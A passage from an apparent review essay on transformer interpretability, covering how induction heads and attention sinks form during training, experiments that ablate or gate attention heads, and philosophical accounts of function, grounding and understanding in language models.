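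"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no ablations for its full-scale models. It also has only about 15 snapshots of each large model, which makes it less surprising that induction heads appear to form at the same time as in-context learning jumps. The paper warns that the level score after the jump could hide later changes. The model keeps getting better at predicting the 50th token, so maintaining the same lead at the 500th may take new mechanisms. The paper therefore presents its case as stronger for the time of the jump than for the end of training. The time of the jump matters more for a claim about selected effects, because that is when the optimiser was building the heads.

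### Why the change is abrupt

Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings that could explain the jump. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, looked for an explanation in a two-layer attention-only model. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the model had to predict. The labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so memorising them didn't help. For a long time, the model divided its prediction evenly between the two labels in the sequence. Then induction heads formed and accuracy jumped from about 50% to 99.99%.

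To find the cause of the sudden drop in loss, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they held some activations at the values a working circuit would produce, from the first step of training, and let the rest of the network learn. When they supplied a complete previous-token head, the sudden drop still occurred, but after about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except the copying of the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly. They concluded that the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying have to develop together.

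A simplified version of the toy model shows why this produces a jump. Let a, b and c be three numbers whose product should be 1, with the loss ½(1 − abc)². The gradient for a is −(1 − abc)bc. If all three start at 0.1, each has a gradient of about −0.01, so they all change slowly. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, the gradient for a is −0.9, and a improves immediately. Similarly, giving more attention to the right label brings no benefit until the head can copy it.

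The three parts also respond to different features of the data. More kinds of character delayed only the matching, while more labels delayed only the copying. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) isolates the necessary parts in a different minimal model, whose training it reduces to 19 numbers, three of which together make up an induction head. When only those three could change, the head still emerged, slightly sooner than before, so in that setting its emergence did not depend on changes in the other 16.

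Singh and colleagues' experiments also bear on whether heads compete, as Garson's theory of function would require. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest from the finished model lowered performance by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then retrained the model from the same starting point with only one head switched on. Every head could learn the task alone, though more slowly than the eight together. The head that had become strongest in the full model learned fastest, and they suggest that the heads may race to reduce the loss. But the second strongest head was among the slowest when trained alone, so the strongest head may have helped it learn in the full model.

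The extra heads seem to have lowered the loss sooner, although most of them were unnecessary in the finished model. Even if ablating a head at the end of training changes nothing, the head may have been useful while it formed, and may have grown stronger for that reason.

### Function-vector heads

Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean that a model can pick up a task from a few examples, which is narrower than a falling loss. For example, given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the model answers "small". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared two kinds of head that other researchers had credited with this ability, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

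Yin and Steinhardt studied two kinds of attention head, induction heads and function-vector heads. A function-vector head's output encodes the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To compute a head's function-vector score, they averaged its output over normal prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with the example answers shuffled, replaced the head's output with that average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

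Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation to remove the highest-scoring induction heads and, separately, the highest-scoring function-vector heads. Both ablations reduced accuracy on few-example tasks, but removing function-vector heads reduced it more. Because the two scores are correlated, removing induction heads also removed some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

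These results correct the broader reading of Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis more than their measurements. People had expected results from small models on one measure to hold for large models on another. When measured by the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the gap narrowed with size. For few-example tasks, both kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model.

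Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training checkpoints from seven of the models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had earlier scored as high on the induction test as dedicated induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

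Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some function-vector heads behave like induction heads earlier in training. Induction may be a stepping stone that training later replaces with something better in the same head. Or these heads may perform both functions, with their induction scores falling only because their attention now has other uses too. They find the second explanation hard to reconcile with the importance of function-vector heads that have low induction scores. The first does not explain function-vector heads that never behaved like induction heads.

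Their induction score measures only where a head attends on repeated random tokens, so a head that attended like an induction head at step 1,000 could already have been writing something other than a copy. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. This would test whether induction heads help function-vector heads develop, which the checkpoints alone can't show.

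### Suppressing attention to grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened during training on the heads in BERT that track grammatical links. They trained BERT from scratch with an extra term in its loss. For each pair of grammatically linked words, the term multiplied the largest attention weight between them by a constant. A positive constant penalised attention between linked words, and a negative one rewarded it.

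In ordinary training, attention to grammatical partners rose sharply as the loss fell steeply, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The model's grammar improved soon after. Chen and colleagues measured grammar with BLiMP, which tests whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair the higher probability. Guessing would score 0.50. The table gives averages over three random starting points after 100,000 steps, along with scores on GLUE, a set of general language tasks.

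| Attention to grammatical partners | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of attention is necessary for grammatical ability. However, a score of 0.67 is well above chance, and they acknowledge that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of what it lost. The penalty also affected more than grammar, because grammatically related words are often adjacent and the model lost a convenient way to read neighbouring words for any purpose. The experiment shows that attention between these words helps BERT learn, but it is weaker evidence about heads that specialise in grammar.

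Penalising such attention raised BERT's loss from 1.77 to 2.02. This counts against the idea that the attention merely accompanies something useful, since penalising it should then have changed the loss little. The optimiser responds only to how well BERT fills in masked words, and passing the BLiMP grammar test is a further consequence. The loss is therefore better evidence than the BLiMP score about why training strengthened these heads.

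The brief early penalty improved the model slightly, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think that, early in training, BERT can learn another strategy that competes with attention to grammar. A longer penalty prevented the sharp rise in grammatical attention, and lifting the penalty just as the competing strategy was emerging produced the worst models.

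### When another strategy takes over the parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which induction forms and then fades. They used handwritten characters again, but each class now kept the same label throughout training. A model could find the label next to the matching character in the sequence, as an induction circuit does, or it could memorise which label goes with which class and pick that label from the two in the sequence.

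The researchers swapped the two labels in test sequences to see which strategy the model was using. Early in training, the model gave the swapped label, but by the end it gave the memorised one. It had used induction first and then switched to memorisation, even though induction still gave correct answers on the training data.

During this transition, the induction heads in the second layer became part of the rival strategy with almost no change to their own parameters. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, all but the very earliest behaved much as before. The first-layer heads did change, from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Freezing the first layer at a given checkpoint stopped the shift between strategies at that point.

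It is odd that induction appeared at all, since the model later stopped using it. Singh and colleagues trained another model on data with reshuffled labels, which only induction could solve, and it learned very slowly. It learned quickly when given the finished second layer from the ordinary run. That layer might have kept traces of the earlier induction, so they also tried second layers from a model trained only on sequences that could be solved by memorising. Induction formed only with layers saved after about 10 to 32 million sequences.

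Usefulness alone does not explain why these induction heads formed when they did. On the reshuffled data, induction was the only way to succeed, yet it took much longer to appear. In the ordinary run, the slow growth of the rival strategy helped build parts that induction also needed. The second-layer heads copy the label they attend to throughout training, but they continue patterns from the context only in the early period.

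Singh and colleagues also found that induction emerged and lasted when they made the character in the context an exact copy of the one in the question, rather than another drawing of the same class. The same change made induction last in a 12-layer model. The data therefore affect both whether a mechanism forms during training and whether it lasts.

Muşat describes heads that build on earlier ones without replacing them. In a 24-layer network that learned to follow chains such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b", an induction circuit for the first step appeared abruptly after 450 passes through the data. Later heads emerged in order, each reusing those before it. The loss covered every step of the chain. When it covered only the final answer, all 64 networks trained this way failed, even though their chains were shorter than those in the matching successful runs. This suggests that the first head formed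 because the first step was rewarded directly, and that it contributed to longer chains only later. However, a failed network does not show which head was missing.

### Telling a selected effect from a by-product

Garson points out that a nose helps people breathe and holds up glasses, but only breathing is its function. Biologists call a trait a spandrel if it arose as a side effect of something else. Chen and colleagues warn that researchers who study finished networks can mistake spandrels for essential parts.

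Retraining the model without the repetitions, the test suggested earlier, can leave the question open. Suppose a researcher removes only repeated names from the text and keeps other repeated phrases. If the induction head then fails to form, repeated names were necessary. If it forms as before, they were unnecessary but might still have contributed in the original run, because the other repeated phrases could have been enough without them. Gradients recorded during that run would help the researcher work out how much each contributed.

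Changing the text can't separate two effects of a head when the same output produces both. For example, the induction heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for names promote repeated tokens and also supply a position signal that later heads use to steer the prediction away from the repeated name. To test whether the position signal helped the induction heads form, a researcher could rerun training with the forward computation intact but block the gradient that reaches them through those later heads. If the induction heads formed just as before, the position signal began as a by-product. It could still help maintain them afterward, because once later heads depend on the signal, the gradient through those heads can push the induction heads to keep sending it.

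Ablating heads in the finished model can also mislead, because a head may remain after it stops being useful. Chen and colleagues compare some traits to the human tailbone, which has lost its original use. A head might become obsolete during training while other components continue to cancel or adjust for its output. Removing it would then hurt the model's performance, even though the model no longer benefits from it.

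Heads whose role changes during training raise a different problem for the historical account. In the 2024 experiments by Singh and colleagues, first-layer heads contributed directly to the model's predictions early in training, but by the end affected them only through the second layer. If every past effect that strengthened a head counted as its function, these heads would be malfunctioning even though the model is 99.99% accurate. Similarly, a head that once continued repetitions and now carries function vectors would be a failed induction head. It seems better to count only the effects that recently strengthened or maintained a head.

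A head's recent effects can be hard to find. Once a model predicts repetitions almost perfectly, they add very little to the gradient, so what a head does best may barely affect its updates. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. In those runs, a head generally keeps its strength only if some part of the gradient keeps restoring it, and that part shows which effect is maintaining the head. Without weight decay, a head can persist because nothing changes it.

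## Why models attend to the first token

In most large language models, many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named such a token an attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). Researchers have studied sinks by reading weights, removing tokens, dissecting small models, following training and changing the architecture, so we can directly compare what each method can establish about them.

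### How common attention sinks are

Researchers usually average each head's attention weight on the first token over many texts and count the heads whose average exceeds a threshold. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) uses a threshold of 0.3, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) uses 0.8 for Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

| Model | Threshold | Heads above it |
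|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.3 | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78% |

The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models are closely related, so the gap between 99% and 46% probably comes mostly from the stricter threshold. Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the largest model's attention goes to the first token, but their table counts attention heads, not the amount of attention.

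The pattern barely depends on the text's meaning. When Gu and colleagues fed Llama 3 8B random tokens, 91% of its heads still passed the test, but none did when the input was a single token repeated throughout. In a model with rotary encodings, every position in such a text has the same residual stream, so the residual stream no longer distinguishes the first position.

### Separator tokens in BERT

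BERT showed a similar pattern in 2019, although its sinks were mostly the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues found that over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly.

Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to a separator is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. They based this on the head that tracks direct objects, which mostly attends to a separator from words other than nouns. They also considered whether separators collect information about the whole passage for other heads to read. If so, the separators themselves should attend broadly, but heads processing a separator gave more than 90% of their weight to separators.

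They tested the idea by measuring how much a slight change in the attention weight on a separator would change the loss. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, the effect was very small. Kobayashi and colleagues later found that the transformed vectors at separators are short, which helps explain this result.

### What happens when the first tokens are missing

A chatbot that runs all day can't keep the keys and values of every earlier token in memory. Xiao and colleagues found that when a model keeps only the most recent ones, its predictions collapse once those of the first tokens are dropped.

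"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens. On a long book, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly matters. Removing the first tokens raised perplexity from 12 to 18 in Falcon 7B, but from 15 to 460 in MPT 7B.

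Removing a token from the softmax raises every other weight, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the BERT result, where small changes to the weight on a sink had little effect. Suppose the first token has a score of 6 and 50 later tokens each have a score of 0. The exponentials are 403 for the first token and 1 for each later token, so the first token gets a weight of 0.89 and the other 50 share 0.11. If the first token is removed, those 50 share the full weight of 1, and the head adds about nine times as much of their values to the residual stream. In a model with thousands of such heads, this could easily ruin the predictions even if the first token's value contributes nothing.

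### How a head can stay quiet

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head cannot give every position a weight near zero. It can still write almost nothing if its value vectors cancel out or if it attends to a position whose value vector is very short.

Once a head concentrates on one position, cancellation is no longer enough. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a simple bound. Suppose the sink receives a weight of at least 1 − ε, no value vector is longer than V, and the head's output is no longer than δ. Then:

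length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the sink's value vector can have a length of at most 0.17. Gu and colleagues found that the first token in Llama 3 8B has both high attention scores and much shorter value vectors than other tokens. Its keys are short too, but its scores are high because the keys point in nearly the same direction as most queries.

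Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first token usually becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it. But training data can move the sink. When Gu and colleagues randomised the first two tokens of every training passage, the sink mostly moved to the second. When they put the same token in the second or third position of every passage, the sink moved there.

### Switching a head off when it has nothing to add

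Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that sinks let a head be active on some texts and dormant on others. They trained a one-layer transformer on strings of characters. Each character usually depended only on the one before it, but after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character repeated the one before the trigger. The feed-forward network learned the ordinary transitions, and the head learned the copying. After a trigger, the head attended to the character it had to copy. After other characters, it attended to a start token with a very short value vector. Removing the head ruined the copying and left the other predictions unchanged.

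The gradient of the loss L with respect to an attention score explains how this arises. For a sink with attention weight a and value v in a head with output o, this gradient is a(v − o) · dL/do. If v is close to zero, it is roughly −a(o · dL/do). When a smaller output would lower the loss, o · dL/do is positive, so the optimiser raises the sink's score. Guo and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of their model, that a short value vector makes the score grow and a high score makes the value vector shrink.

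Their theorem also allows solutions with a weak sink, in which the start token's value cancels what the other tokens contribute. This cancellation depends on the simplifying assumption that every text contains the same number of each character. If the counts vary, one fixed vector can't cancel the contributions in every text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve a task in which a head must act only after a trigger. It also shows that attention based on ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one, can solve the same task with no weight on the start token.

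Guo and colleagues found similar evidence in full-sized models. Using published training checkpoints of OLMo 7B, they saw attention to the sinks in one layer rise to over 90% while the sinks' value vectors shrank, though they followed this on a single short prompt. In Llama 2 7B, they found a head that attends to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on computer code. Zeroing its output raised the loss considerably on code and barely at all on Wikipedia. The head's attention changes between the two kinds of text as the no-op account predicts. The small effect on Wikipedia would be weaker evidence on its own, because later layers can compensate for an ablated head.

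### Keeping positions distinct

Barbero and colleagues propose that attention sinks benefit the model as a whole. Attention mixes information between positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions may become too similar to be useful. Heads that attend to a sink mix less information, which would help keep the vectors distinct.

Their argument rests on a bound on how much changing one token can affect the final vector at another position. Apart from a constant, the bound multiplies the attention weights along each route between the two positions and adds the products. A three-step route with a weight of 0.2 at each step contributes 0.008. If a sink reduces each weight to 0.02, the same route contributes 0.000008.

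Barbero and colleagues found that changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B altered the vectors at other positions much more without the start token than with it. Removing the token may simply break the model, which weakens this evidence. In small models they trained with a fixed start token, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on passages of different lengths. Sinks hardly appeared with 128-token passages and became much more common with longer ones, although the losses were similar. This fits the over-mixing account, but it could also be because a head with nothing to add has more irrelevant tokens to avoid in a longer passage.

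The Llama 3.1 results support the further prediction that larger models have more sinks. Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found this trend only in Pythia. Their lower threshold of 0.3 may have hidden the trend in other families, since nearly all heads in some models already exceeded it.

The clearest evidence for separating the two accounts comes from one-layer transformers, which develop strong sinks on the trigger tasks even though mixing cannot build up over many layers. Sinks can therefore form without protecting against over-mixing, although that protection could still strengthen them in deep models. A better test would train deep models on a task where every head can add useful information at every position. If sinks still formed, the no-op account would be incomplete.

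### A by-product of softmax and optimisation

Barbero and colleagues reason that sinks must do something important because they are so widespread, but sinks could also be a side effect of an architecture that many models share. Gu and colleagues tested which parts of the architecture and training affect whether sinks form, using models with about 60 million parameters. In one test, they added an extra key to each head, with its value fixed at zero. In another, they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others.

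| Model | Heads with a first-token sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra zero-value key | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, weights not forced to sum to one | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights forced to sum to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Standard softmax, five times the weight decay | 41.1% | 3.80 |

The two sigmoid rows suggest that softmax's sum-to-one rule matters more than its exponential. In models with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with a sigmoid that lacks this rule reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10. Stronger weight decay produced more sinks and worse predictions, so the number of sinks is not a simple measure of how useful they are.

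Gu and colleagues' results also support the no-op account. When they made the extra key's fixed value vector much longer, heads stopped using that key and attended to the first token again. In one version, 1.5% of heads had a sink on the extra key, compared with 73.3% when its value was zero. Heads seem to put the weight on a key whose value barely changes their output.

The no-op account does less to explain why so much weight goes to a single token, since a head that needed only to add a constant vector could spread its weight over several. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that gradient descent itself pushes softmax weights towards concentrated patterns, which may be the cause. The long residual vectors that often accompany sinks also look like a by-product of optimisation. When Guo and colleagues replaced the Adam optimiser with plain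 gradient descent in a three-layer model, these vectors disappeared but the sinks remained.

### Giving heads another way to stay quiet

If heads attend to the first token because they have no other way to keep their output small, giving them another way should reduce that attention. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provided one by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the residual stream at the current position. When the gate is near zero, the head contributes almost nothing, wherever it attends.

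They compared several gates in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Gate | Average weight on first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Separate gates for each dimension of each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
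| Gates on the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Gates that cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The gates in the last row add almost the same machinery as the best ones, but they can't close, and the sink remains. Gates on the values also leave much of the sink in place. They depend on the position a head reads from, so they can't silence the head just because the current token has no use for it. As *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) notes, the output gate does not directly change the attention weights. The weight on the first token must therefore fall because training with the gate produces different queries and keys.

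The table does not show that removing the sink improves a model. Gates that couldn't close left the sink almost intact but still lowered perplexity by 0.126, nearly half the improvement from the best gates. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of gating's benefit to the extra non-linear step between the value and output matrices. On a long-text benchmark at 32,000 tokens, the longest length used in training, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated model 79.5. After the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. Sinks may make such extensions harder, but Qiu and colleagues have no rigorous explanation of why.

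Another approach adds a learned term to the softmax's denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. For a score sⱼ and a learned number b:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(sₖ))

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding exp(b) to the softmax denominator is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary weights by a gate. For example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials sum to 11.11. If b = 3, exp(b) is 20.09, so the gate is 11.11 / (11.11 + 20.09), or 0.36. The weights fall from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

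A learned term does not always remove the sink. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have one for each head, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still finds sinks on the first token. It suggests that these models use the first token to add a constant vector, which the learned term can't do because it has no value. This explanation can't hold for every model, since the extra zero-value key, which also adds nothing, eliminated the sink in Gu and colleagues' small models. That key may have worked better because its score could vary with the query, whereas b is the same for every query.

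Developers have since added gates to larger models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses them in the quarter of its layers that have full attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that Qiu and colleagues' evidence does not cover the architectures or text lengths now in use.

Models without softmax might show whether the sum-to-one rule is the only cause of sinks, but the evidence conflicts. Mamba carries information forward in a running state instead of computing attention weights. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* cites earlier work reporting that Mamba-based models have no sinks, while *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong sink. The second result uses "hidden attention", which rewrites Mamba's computation as if it had attention weights,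 so the disagreement may partly be about what counts as a sink.

### Sinks that do write something

Fesser and colleagues show that two sinks can look identical in an attention plot but function differently. In what they call broadcast, many positions attend to a sink with a value vector of ordinary length, so the head adds nearly the same substantial vector to all of them. They found both kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. In one model, sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while many in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length.

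Interventions confirmed the difference between no-op and broadcast sinks. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero changed little, but preventing heads from attending to it was disruptive, much as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value was also disruptive. Gates eliminated the no-op sinks that the researchers could detect but increased the number of broadcast sinks.

These results may not apply to the first token of a language model. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so a sink can collect information from the whole image, whereas the first token in a language model can attend only to itself. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an argument that sinks in models combining images and text carry global information. If they do, a sink in the first position can still supply only information determined by its own token and the model's parameters, and anything specific to the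 rest of the input must come from elsewhere.

### Purpose or side effect

The three accounts largely address different questions. The sum-to-one rule explains why a softmax head needs a sink to keep its output small, the no-op account describes what the sink does for the head, and the over-mixing account describes what heads with small outputs might do for the model. All three could be true of the same head. They conflict only if someone claims that sinks are useless, or that sinks exist because they prevent over-mixing.

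On the causal-role account, attending to the first token can reasonably be said to have a purpose, because it contributes to a head's capacity to act on code and have little effect on prose. Limiting the spread of information may be another role, but the Gemma experiment doesn't establish this.

"Purpose" is also defensible on the historical account, if optimisation can give a head a derived function. The gradient strengthens a sink when a smaller output would lower the loss, and OLMo's checkpoints show the expected changes in attention and values. There is no comparable evidence that preventing over-mixing strengthened any sink. "Side effect" better describes the long residual vectors and the additional sinks that appear with stronger weight decay.

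Deployment can give the first token a function of its own. If a clinic runs a model on a day-long transcript and its software always retains the first four tokens, those tokens, even if they are only line breaks, keep the predictions stable.

The transformer's designers did not plan for attention sinks, so the pattern is a side effect of their design. When engineers add a gate that lets a head add little to the output, they provide for that function deliberately, but they assign it to the gate, and the first token then receives much less attention.

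## From the functions of heads to understanding

A head can have the function of copying names even if the model understands nothing about the people who bear them. Similarly, a metal strip in a thermostat can have the function of closing a switch when the room gets cold, but nobody concludes that the thermostat understands heating. For the model to understand something, such as Mary or the store, its internal states have to be about that thing, and the model as a whole has to understand it. The first condition can hold without the second. Many philosophers hold that the activity of certain neurons in the visual cortex is about edges in the scene, but a neuron doesn't understand edges.

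### How a vector could be about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defend the step from functions to aboutness in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They start from a puzzle Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 about AI systems that work with symbols. Suppose someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more characters, so it is hard to see how any character could stand for a thing in the world. A language model computes with vectors instead of symbols, but it too learns from text. The vector grounding problem is whether its vectors can be about things in their own right, not only because people interpret the output that way.

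People use "grounding" to mean linking a word to sights and movements, to other words, to the common ground between two speakers, or to a body of recorded knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that all of these links connect one representation with another, so they don't explain how any representation came to be about the world. The kind that matters is referential grounding, which links a representation to the thing it represents.

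They illustrate the difference with an imaginary brain implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would connect the word "dog" with how dogs look and sound. But like a language model, it would have only records of other people's encounters with dogs, so adding pictures to the training data can't solve the problem by itself. In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models have since become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools. A tool that returns a live thermometer reading would at least shorten the causal chain between the model and the weather.

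On their account, a state must meet two conditions to be about the world. First, it must carry information about its subject through some causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. But smoke isn't about fire, partly because smoke can't be mistaken. Second, the state must have acquired the function of carrying that information, through selection or learning. Neurons that detect edges have this function because of their evolutionary history, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is there. A historical account of function therefore matters for meaning because it supplies the standard by which a state can be wrong.

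Resemblance to the world is not enough for understanding. After seeing the numerical codes for some colours, GPT-3 could produce roughly the right codes for others, so its colour vectors probably match the structure of colour fairly well. But Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the old objection that some mapping between two sets of things is nearly always available. The perfect alignments between an algorithm and untrained networks illustrate the same problem.

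They think language models can meet the causal condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only through what others have said or written, yet they can still think about it. A model trained on human writing is likewise connected to uranium through what people have written about it.

The function is harder to establish, because a model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for further functions that depend on the world, and their best candidate comes from fine-tuning by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. A fluent answer still fails the standard of truthfulness if it is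 false. They also suggest that a prompt with worked examples can set a temporary standard of the same kind, as the colour codes did for GPT-3.

### Text, raters or facts

Suppose many training texts claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. When the model predicts the next words of such a text, the optimiser rewards it for repeating the myth rather than stating the truth. A state that makes the model continue the myth is doing what training strengthened it to do. If the state has a function, that function seems to concern what people write, and to involve the facts only where people write the truth.

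Fine-tuning may not remove the difficulty. Perhaps pre-training, the long first stage on raw text, gives a model's states the function of tracking what people write, and fine-tuning only redirects them towards what the raters believe. Fine-tuning would then correct the model about the Great Wall only if the raters knew better, because raters who believed the myth would reward the model for repeating it.

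Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. One reason for doubt is that a text-only model borrows its link to the world from the people who write its training texts and rate its answers. Borrowing alone is a weak objection, because anyone who learns about uranium from a book borrows the link too. But that reader has handled metal and felt heavy things, and the book connects uranium with them. A text-only model has no such experience to build on. Everyone else in the chain of testimony does, and it is not obvious that the model can borrow the link without it.

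The objection about function is harder to answer. When raters prefer a true answer, it is usually because they believe it, and they usually believe it because it is true. The reward therefore depends on both the belief and the fact. If the two agreed in every case the raters judged, we can't determine from the training history which one the model's states have the function of tracking. Rewarding a model only when its program runs and gives the right result would help, because success would then depend on the program's behaviour rather than on anyone's opinion of it. That would ground states about programs, though not obviously states about walls and moons.

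There is also some early evidence about what fine-tuning for truthfulness changed. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, gave truthful answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. The philosopher Lisa Titus points out that nearly all of the gain came from the model giving replies such as "I have no comment" when it would otherwise have been wrong. She infers that the training may only have suppressed answers that the prompt did not strongly predict. That is possible, but to withhold mainly wrong answers, the model would still need internal states that carry some information about when it is likely to be wrong.

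The grounding problem is much easier for states that are about the text itself, because the model receives the text directly. In the story about Dr. Hilty, the previous-token head writes a signal at "Hilty" that "Dr." came before. The token "Dr." caused the signal, and the optimiser plausibly strengthened the head for passing on this information. The signal can also be wrong: if a researcher replaced it with the one from "Mrs. Hilty", the induction head would read the wrong information and miss the match. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, the signal is about a token in the text, not about doctors. Many of the best-understood heads carry this kind of information.

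### Three kinds of understanding

Coelho Mollo and Millière expressly leave open whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore raises the question of what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One possible answer is that it gives a model's states a subject matter. A model can hardly understand bridges if none of its states are about bridges, but it could have a state about every bridge in the world without grasping how bridges relate to rivers, roads or weight.

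Beckmann and Queloz start from the view, shared by many philosophers, that understanding consists in seeing how things connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Attention's part |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | Brings in context, so that "bank" near "mud" and "fish" is treated as a riverbank |
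| State-of-the-world | Different things, through facts about them | Carries facts and earlier events to the position that needs them |
| Principled | Many facts, through a rule that generates them | Varies with the algorithm |

Attention always works together with other parts of the model. In a text about the Golden Gate Bridge, heads can carry information about "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge". The feed-forward network there then combines the two into a feature for that specific bridge and adds associated facts, such as its location in San Francisco. Later heads can carry those facts to wherever the model needs them to answer a question. The value and output matrices of heads also store some facts, but Beckmann and Queloz place most factual recall in the feed-forward networks.

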